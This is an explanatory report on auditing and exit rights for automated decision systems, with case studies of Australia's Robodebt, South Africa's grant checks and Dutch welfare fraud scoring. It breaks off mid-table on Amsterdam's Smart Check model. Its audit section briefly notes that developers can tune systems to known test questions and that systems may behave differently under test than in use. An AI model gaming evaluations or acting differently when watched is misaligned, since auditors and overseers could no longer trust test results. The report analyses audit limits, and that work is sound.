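# Auditability and exit rights as safeguards for AI-driven financial, technological and governmental systems

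## What it means to audit an automated system, and to be able to leave it

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about someone, who usually sees only the result. Some systems apply fixed rules that an official or manager wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past data. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to calculate benefits and look for fraud.

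People who worry about error, bias or abuse in these systems often propose two safeguards, auditability and exit. Auditability means that somebody independent of the operator can check the system. Exit means that people and institutions can stop using the system, or stop being subject to it, without undue loss. Both ideas are older than AI. Accountants audited companies long before anyone audited software, and the standard account of exit comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

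### Audit and auditability

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, done by someone independent of the people who run it. Auditability is whatever makes that check possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies the term to both the design of the software and the habits of the organisation around it, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The most concrete part is the audit trail, a time-stamped record that lets an outsider reconstruct a past decision.

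Auditability is different from transparency and explainability, though writers often confuse them. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability means making the system's workings understandable to people. A lender could be transparent because it publishes all its source code, yet nobody could audit its refusal of an applicant if it kept no record of which version was running that day. A neural network that no one can explain may still be auditable if its operator logs every input and output and lets an inspector run tests.

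An audit can also take place where there is little auditability. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending, has a secret formula. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The maker, Northpointe, disputed the charge of bias. The long quarrel that followed was partly due to the secrecy of the formula, which Verma and colleagues blame, but the two sides were also using different measures of fairness. Access to the code could not have settled which measure to use. An audit needs a standard that the parties accept, or at least one that somebody has the authority to set.

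Auditors vary in how independent they are of the organisation they audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, which it does not hire. Internal auditors see the most, but their results rarely reach outsiders, and outsiders do not much trust them. Third parties see very little, because many work without the organisation's cooperation and some without its knowledge.

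### What auditors get to see

An auditor with black-box access, the most limited kind, can send the system inputs and look at the outputs but cannot see its code, data or internal workings. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor of a loan system might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the answers differ. This kind of test provides evidence about the system actually in use and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. It can also be used on different systems, because it does not depend on how they work inside. However, it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they were careful, both of which a court may want to know.

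Black-box tests can miss faults even in the behaviour they are meant to check. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Auditors also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If a filter catches a model's bad answers before they reach the user, a black-box auditor sees only the filtered result, not what the model produced. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box results match the system's behaviour in practice only if the operator connects the auditor to the same system that customers get, and if that system behaves under test as it does in use, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the match is guaranteed.

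White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training), observe its internal activity as it handles an input, and train it further. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the output, and use this to search for failures deliberately rather than find them by chance. Further training can bring out harmful abilities that stay dormant in ordinary use. There are many levels of access between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers before it gives one. Much remains hidden even with the full set of weights, including where the data came from and why the developers made their choices.

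How much the source code reveals depends on the kind of system. If the software applies fixed rules, the code contains those rules, and a competent reader can check them against the statute or the contract. If the software learned from data, the code shows how the developers built the model and what they trained it to optimize, which can matter a great deal. Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the choice or drop it. Access to the code would still not have let an auditor predict what a given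 user would see, since one procedure can produce many different models.

The same limit applies to training data. An auditor can see whether a group is missing or scarce in the data and check whether the developer had the right to use the data. But two models trained on identical data may differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who examines only the data may suspect a problem with the model but can seldom confirm it.

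The remaining sources of evidence are documents and staff interviews. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and include in it design records, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. This evidence can show who knew about a fault and when, which no experiment on the model can. But its reliability depends on the quality of the records and the candour of the staff, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers commonly treat documentation as slow, optional work.

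Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers on access suggest. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and say that it will not always suffice, so the two papers differ over how much more to ask for. Cen and Alur would decide that the way a statistician designs an experiment. The auditor presumes, for example, that the system complies with the law, sets a tolerable rate of false alarms, and then works out what evidence could overturn the presumption. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny, and they want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. The second demand is easier to meet and harder to argue with. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor spent a week querying the system or a year inside the company. Some proposals for auditing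 AI developers would address this with assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

### Auditing as ritual

More access does not by itself make a good audit. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argued that the demand for audits had exceeded what audits can do, and that they often damage the organisations they are supposed to improve. He described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects auditors produces things they can check, such as policies, sign-offs and minutes, and in time its staff may take more care over these than over the work itself.

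The warning bears on a choice that auditors of AI now face. They can test how a system responds to different inputs, or they can examine how its developer governs itself, such as who approves a release and who keeps the risk register. Verma and colleagues describe governance audits as more complete because they can reach the causes of bad behaviour, and the EU's AI Act leans towards them. But governance audits are also the most exposed to Power's objection, since a company can have a risk committee and complete files while its model still turns down the wrong people. Testing outputs partly remedies this, until developers know the test well enough to build their systems to pass it.

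In The Independent in the mid-1990s, Power accepted that audits, "often very demanding ones", are necessary. But he complained that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit push out other kinds of accountability, above all the local, face-to-face kind, in which people answer directly to those they serve.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman studied what people do when a firm, a club or a government gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaint, appeal, protest or vote, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could easily leave.

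Economists of the time trusted exit. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views by moving their children, and dismissed the alternative as "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Managers who see customers leave learn that something is wrong, but they may need complaints to find out what it is. Exit can also weaken voice. When the parents who care most about schooling move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who would have fought for improvement, and officials may welcome the lack of complaints. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman went further and argued that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may have an interest in opening a small exit for the people whose voice would be awkward. An agency with error-prone benefits software could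 do the same by assigning a human caseworker to every claimant who has a lawyer, while leaving the software running for everyone else.

Later theorists have disagreed about whether voice has any force of its own. In a 2017 formal model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or accept the loss. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen and the citizen could realistically leave, so voice without the power to exit achieves nothing. Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, replies that the model leaves out the hard part of politics, which is how people come to act together. If a dictator multiplies water fees by five, people who cannot get water elsewhere have a strong reason to join a protest. On Schoppa's account, leaders respond when exit is easy and also when it is impossible.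 They are less likely to respond when enough people can leave to weaken the protest but too few to hurt the provider.

Schoppa's argument is persuasive for water fees, because everybody in town gets the same bill. But automated decisions arrive one at a time, and a person who receives a wrong one may not know that thousands of others did too. People who cannot leave a system have a motive to speak up, but they also have to know that they share a problem. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) lists three conditions for effective public challenge to AI companies: the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. An audit can supply the last of these.

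### Three kinds of exit, and what makes one credible

Exit from a software system can mean that a person refuses an automated decision, an institution changes its supplier, or a society switches the system off.

An individual usually refuses an automated system by opting out in advance or requesting human review afterwards, and some laws on hiring software now provide for one or the other. The system stays in place for everybody else. When an institution changes supplier, as when a bank moves its fraud detection to another vendor, all its customers move too, whether or not they had a say. Switching a system off ends it for everyone, including the people it suited. Several American police departments scaled back or abandoned crime-prediction software after activists spent years finding out how it worked. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written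 without us*, would make switching off the default for small, community-run AI systems. A local historical society's assistant, for example, might have a three-year charter and retire when it expired unless the board voted to renew it.

A right to leave may exist on paper and be useless. Five tests help to tell whether an exit is credible, meaning that people can use it in practice:

- **Destination.** There must be somewhere to go, whether a rival service, a human decision-maker or an older procedure that still works.
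- **Time.** People must have long enough to learn of a problem and act before it hurts them.
- **Cost.** The fees, effort and disruption of leaving must be bearable.
- **Portability.** People must be able to take their data, money or work with them. Stanger's example is the store of conversations and corrections that a person builds up with one company's AI model and cannot move to a competitor, as one can move a phone number.
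- **No penalty.** The operator must not punish those who leave, for instance by treating refusal as grounds for suspicion.

Many everyday opt-outs fail. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, contrasts them with medical research, where participants can generally withdraw consent at any time. A phone owner can turn off location tracking in a social media app, but a ride-hailing app still collects the owner's location, and companies can combine sources to fill the gap. Giving up the phone would work, but the owner would lose touch with other people. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had underrated such burdens. In a follow-up article of the same title, Hirschman recalled having treated exit as generally free of burdens, except where loyalty was present, and voice as the burdensome option.

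### How the two safeguards depend on each other

A little arithmetic shows why an audit is worth more to people who can leave, and an exit is worth more to people who have an audit. Suppose a user will leave a service when the chance of harm, as the user believes it to be, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost of leaving:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the possible loss *L* is 5,000 euros and the cost of leaving *c* is 150. A user who puts the risk at 1% expects to lose 50 euros, and stays. Then an audit shows that the risk is 5%. The expected loss is now 250 euros, so leaving saves 100 on average. Leaving is worthwhile when the risk is above 3%, which is 150 divided by 5,000.

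If leaving costs 300 euros instead, the user learns of the danger from the same audit but still does best to stay. If leaving costs 150 euros but there is no audit, users could leave but nobody does. The quality of the audit also matters, because a user who only half trusts it, and puts the risk midway between 1% and 5%, does equally well by staying or leaving. The rival service's risk matters too. If it is 2.5%, moving there removes only half the danger, which is worth 125 euros, less than the 150 euros it costs to leave, so the user should stay. An audit of one service is therefore of limited use to its customers until the alternatives have been audited too.

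Real people do not calculate like this. A loss of 5,000 euros would ruin some households, and they would sensibly leave well before the risk reached 3%. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people use information about quality, although it concerns taking up an AI system, not abandoning one. Participants worked through three kinds of task, choosing each round whether to decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information, they delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy score helped participants avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems in the pool, but did not change how often they delegated.

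One group also saw a second score, for data quality, which gave them full information about the systems. They too avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. If the result also applies to leaving a service, publishing an audit will do more to guide people who are already choosing between services than to persuade people who have settled into one to leave.

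Exit rights also affect how an operator responds to an audit. A company whose customers can leave has a commercial reason to fix the problems an auditor finds. Where customers cannot leave, people have to rely on voice, pressing for change through the courts, the press or parliament. Defendants, for example, cannot opt out of a COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores but warned them not to rely on the scores alone.

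Both safeguards reduce efficiency, and audits can also expose secrets. Audits take up staff time and can delay a release. A credible exit requires someone to maintain the alternative, such as caseworkers who can still decide a claim by hand or a second supplier under contract, and in most weeks that spare capacity will look like waste. The more an auditor sees, the easier it becomes to rebuild the product, and Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret. Training data may contain private details about thousands of people, and a fraudster who learns how a detection system works can evade it. Operators also invoke trade secrets simply to keep auditors out. Casper and colleagues think much of the conflict is avoidable, because an auditor can test a model through an interface that does not allow copying, or work in a secure room on the company's premises,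 under the kind of legal duty of confidence that auditors in other industries already accept.

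## Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimants could neither check nor leave

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to identify people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits and to demand the money back. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, applied one fixed rule and did not use machine learning, as the Dutch fraud scores did. The rule was unlawful, and anyone with a calculator could have tested it, but the government kept the details to itself. The people it pursued had no other source of support.

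### How averaging created debts

In Australia, the amount of a benefit depends on the claimant's earnings in each fortnight, which claimants report while they receive payments. The tax office holds income totals for longer periods. Before Robodebt, officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, compared the two sets of records and investigated discrepancies. Robodebt automated the comparison and removed the investigation by officials, as Carney (2026) explains in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

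The Federal Court of Australia describes the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The software took a person's income from the tax record and divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period, 26 for a full year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not supply enough information, the department declared a debt and collected it from later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts.

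Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits only in the second half, while earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, giving an income of A$1,000 in each.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | On benefit? | Earnings reported to Centrelink | Earnings the software assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | A$2,000 each | No | None needed | A$1,000 each |
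| 14–26 | A$0 | Yes | A$0 | A$1,000 each |

The claimant reported their earnings correctly every fortnight but now appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the department demands A$6,500, although it overpaid the claimant nothing.

Averaging is certain to be right only when a person earns the same amount every fortnight, and Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that many claimants' earnings varied. The method was especially unreliable for people who worked part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest, who are largely the people unemployment benefits are meant to help.

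The claimant in the example could have cancelled the debt by proving when the job ended. But this reversed the usual burden of proof, which falls on whoever asserts the debt. Proving the date could also mean finding old payslips, because the scheme reviewed payments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

### The checks that failed

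The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law called for actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 officials told two ministers of the department's advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards mentioned neither the legal risk nor averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, in passages that the Federal Court of Australia quotes, called the statement about assessing income false. It blamed the minister for social services, who had seen the earlier warning, for not asking why it had been left out. The lawyers had been right, but they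 had no power to stop the proposal, and the public could not see their advice.

Claimants could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider an official's decision and replace it. The tribunal rejected averaging as proof of a debt many times. But each ruling settled only the debt in dispute, so the department could accept defeat and keep sending notices to everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions, so it was hard for other claimants to learn of them. Carney argues that the government gamed the review system to avoid accountability. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security decisions, and that the departments have a system for alerting senior officials to important rulings.

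The scheme's closest equivalent to an outside audit was a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Carney criticises the Ombudsman for not examining whether the scheme was legal. The Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced the report. An ombudsman who depends on an agency for documents may learn only what the agency chooses to hand over. A misinformed audit can be worse than none, because the agency can use it to answer critics. The Commission recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, a stronger power to demand information, and a log of communications during investigations.

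Parliamentary committees also looked at the scheme. In Carney's account they had neither the expert submissions nor the staff to find the legal flaw.

### How the scheme ended

A court case about one person's debt, *Amato v Commonwealth*, led the government to stop raising debts on the basis of averaging alone. The government announced the change in November 2019, and on 27 November the Federal Court ruled in Amato's favour. Its orders treated the decision to raise the debt as legally irrational because no evidence supported it.

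According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, gives a higher count of 526,000 people, with 794,000 debts, but a similar total of A$1.751 billion, which the government had to repay or write off. In 2021 the court approved a settlement that added about A$112 million in compensation.

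The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that sat from 2022 to 2023, then made public many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021. Two claimants applied to reopen the case, relying on these documents to make a new allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The new compensation is more than four times the first settlement, though it covers some people whom the earlier deal left out, and a change of government in 2022 may also have helped the claimants.

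About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People from whom the government collected money can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers bereaved people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

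### Why everything depended on appeals

Someone who needs income support to pay the rent has nowhere else to apply, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank can move to another. Giving up the benefit would not have helped either, because the scheme also pursued former claimants. The government could take money from their tax refunds and bank accounts.

Appeal was therefore the only safeguard claimants had, and it was a poor one. The court's figures imply an average debt of about A$4,100 a person, which is a great deal to someone on benefits but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If two in every hundred people appealed and won, and all the debts were the same size, the agency would still keep 98% of the money unless someone made it apply the rulings to people who did not appeal. Those people are unlikely to be the ones with the weakest cases, because administrative burdens, according to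 research Carney cites, fall hardest on people with the fewest resources.

Claimants found one another through an online campaign with the slogan #NotMyDebt. Ministers deflected the campaign, although Schoppa's account of voice would suggest a response because claimants could not leave. Robodebt notices went to a minority whom politicians were already describing as cheats. Complaining also carried a risk. The Royal Commission found that the minister for human services had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. It judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

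### What the automation saved

The government's aim was reasonable, since agencies do overpay some claimants and a computer can compare two databases much faster than staff can. In its 2015 budget, it expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The eventual target was A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, but the scheme delivered A$406 million.

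The Royal Commission estimated that running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million. A minister read out these estimates in 2023 (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). They predate the second settlement, which could raise the loss to more than A$1.1 billion.

Comparing the records cost little and did no harm by itself, since a mismatch is a good reason to review a file. Establishing what each person had earned in each fortnight, as the law required, would have taken staff time, and the expected savings came largely from skipping this step. A lawful version would have cost more per case and produced fewer debts, but it might still have saved money.

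Keeping the rule secret brought no benefit to offset this loss. The rule contained no trade secret, and knowing that the department divided by 26 would not have helped anyone cheat.

### Australia's planned framework

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would have to offer a clear route to review, explain on their websites in plain language how a system works, and make its rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government committed only to considering these ideas, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

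A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 Rowland, Wells and other federal ministers announced in a joint statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that the Attorney-General would develop the framework. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended this in July 2023.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would set more detailed rules. The bill, which is still before parliament, would require agencies to assess risks before they automate and to explain automated decisions to the people affected. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also require a means of human override for high-risk systems, create a public register and let the Ombudsman carry out audits. A smaller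 change, already law, requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, according to a document on the website of the OAIC, the privacy regulator.

Carney tests the reforms made so far by imagining a new scheme that is identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful. He concludes that people could now get their own decisions corrected, but that the reforms do much less to prevent or repair errors that affect everyone in the scheme, and that its workings could still be kept secret. This gap is serious because Robodebt was defeated only because it was unlawful. If parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, as the Department of Social Services had said was necessary, the calculations would have been just as wrong and the Amato case would have been much harder to win.

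Another automated system is coming back into use. In October 2026, Brookes reported in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week. Officials had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. The employment department said it was making IT changes and improving training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

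### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

A South African case partly answers Carney's question, because there the regulations authorised the automated checks. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with little or no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that from April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checked their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else. As with averaging, officials used a rough indicator in place of the fact they needed to know. Rejected applicants also had to appeal online.

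The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the grant's target group at about 18.3 million. The fall does not measure the software's error rate, because the regulations also set the income threshold and defined what counted as income.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023, relying on the constitutional right of access to social assistance. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those behind the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold. In-person applications would be a limited kind of exit, since applicants could avoid the agency's website but would still depend on the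 agency.

The government appealed. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. That estimate is for expanding the grant, so it is little guide to the cost of replacing the automated checks. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and its judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The court had not ruled by 25 November, as Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people now receive the grant, and the government is holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

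## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and the audits that opened it

Robodebt calculated each person's debt, but Dutch agencies have mostly used software at an earlier step, to decide whom to investigate. A program scores each claimant on the likelihood of fraud or error, and officials investigate those with the highest scores. A high score can lead to demands for bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit, though it does not by itself end a benefit. As in Australia, claimants have no other agency to turn to. Judges, state auditors and journalists have examined several of these systems, and how much they learned depended heavily on what the operators let them see.

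### SyRI, a model the court could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) let Dutch agencies combine their records and search them for signs of benefit, tax and employment fraud. From 2014, the law behind it allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, property and fines. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined the suit. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the mechanism as far as the state was willing to reveal it.

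A risk model consisted of indicators, links between data and a cut-off point. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, with more points for rarer circumstances, and a total below the cut-off produced no hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate removed false hits and filed the rest as risk reports, which the government could keep for two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, though they could ask whether the register held a report on them.

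The state kept SyRI's indicators, model and data secret, arguing that citizens "could then adjust their conduct accordingly". The secrecy made it harder for the state to prove its case. The claimants alleged that SyRI used deep learning, a form of machine learning that is hard to interpret. The state replied that it used a simple decision tree to compare existing records. The court said it could not assess whether the state was right or see how the inspectorate had validated the models. Agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that the system would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

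In February 2020 the court ruled that the law violated the right to private life. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But the court could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate without insight into the model or other legal safeguards to compensate. That wording leaves room for a secret model that an independent body has inspected, and the court noted that no independent third party reviewed SyRI projects beforehand.

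### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over another campaign against benefits fraud. Over six years, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and some into poverty.

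Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reported that the tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles, and that officials penalised families on suspicion alone. Press coverage in a document on the Maryland General Assembly's website dates the system to 2013 and lists dual nationality and low income among its risk indicators. The authority also kept secret blacklists for two decades, and people on them could not find out why they were listed.

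It is uncertain how much of the damage the model caused. In *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes the model as one of the methods of selecting parents for investigation and says the extent of its role remains unclear. The model was launched in 2013, so it cannot have prompted the repayment demand that Chermaine Leysner, a mother whose case Politico described, received in 2012. An audit of the model could have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have revealed that officials were treating suspicion as proof, which did much of the harm.

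### Nine algorithms and a list of basic requirements

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the work of national government, had already begun to examine algorithms. The government had no set of basic requirements for them, so the auditors wrote one, with questions tied to specific risks. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that agencies put the government's interests ahead of citizens' and took little account of ethics.

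The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, and six failed. The court explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that it looked for algorithms with a large impact on the public and a high risk of irresponsible use, and chose a mix of policy areas and types of algorithm.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
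| Driver testing office | Decides whether a person is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national has already registered | Failed: no agreement with the outside developer on who was responsible for what |
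| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Failed: same gap, and the office could not verify the algorithm's accuracy |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awards housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

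Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors chose the nine partly for their risk, so the failure rate is not an estimate for the whole government. They mostly checked how the organisations managed their algorithms, so a pass is weak evidence of how often an algorithm is wrong. The police failed because nobody had tested the forecasts for bias, and the audit did not establish whether the forecasts were biased.

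The minister responsible for digital policy promised to act. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

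### What Rotterdam's model had learned

Reporters obtained the machine learning model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the system, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", the Pulitzer Center reported, and a member of the city's executive said that neither the input nor the output was biased. The city paused the system in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

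Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the materials. The city handed over the code and eventually the trained model, but withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of it instead. Reporters then found real records, without names, in the code of the file that displayed the charts. The city said this should not have happened.

The model's inputs were 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Each of its 500 decision trees applied up to nine tests to these facts, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value based on the results. Each new tree added during training corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The model combined the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year.

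To find out what drove the scores, the reporters scored two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman. Since nothing else differed, any gap came from the model's use of sex. In the original data, parents appeared in the high-risk group at about 1.7 times their overall share. When the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the over-representation was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from circumstances that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

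Age affected scores the most, with younger people scoring higher. With everything else held constant, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. When the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, high scores were more than five times as common as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

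Bad data may explain some of this. The training set contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative one would have had about 880, so the model had little data on the group it scored most harshly. The city's code included a script to test whether groups were over-represented among high scorers, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

The model also predicted poorly. The city's evaluation found it was 50% better than choosing people at random, and random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, whether deliberately or not. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that found something, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 cases, compared with 210 under random selection, and would find nothing on the other 685 people. Hundreds of people lost their benefits after the system selected them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a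 Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

The reporters had the model and the data, but they could not show that the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. Rotterdam had not given them the results of past investigations, so they could not tell whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores. The city still accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

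### Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had been designing its own system, Smart Check, since 2019. Smart Check screened new welfare applications, a task caseworkers did by hand, and sent suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

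The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that people can interpret and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

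| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

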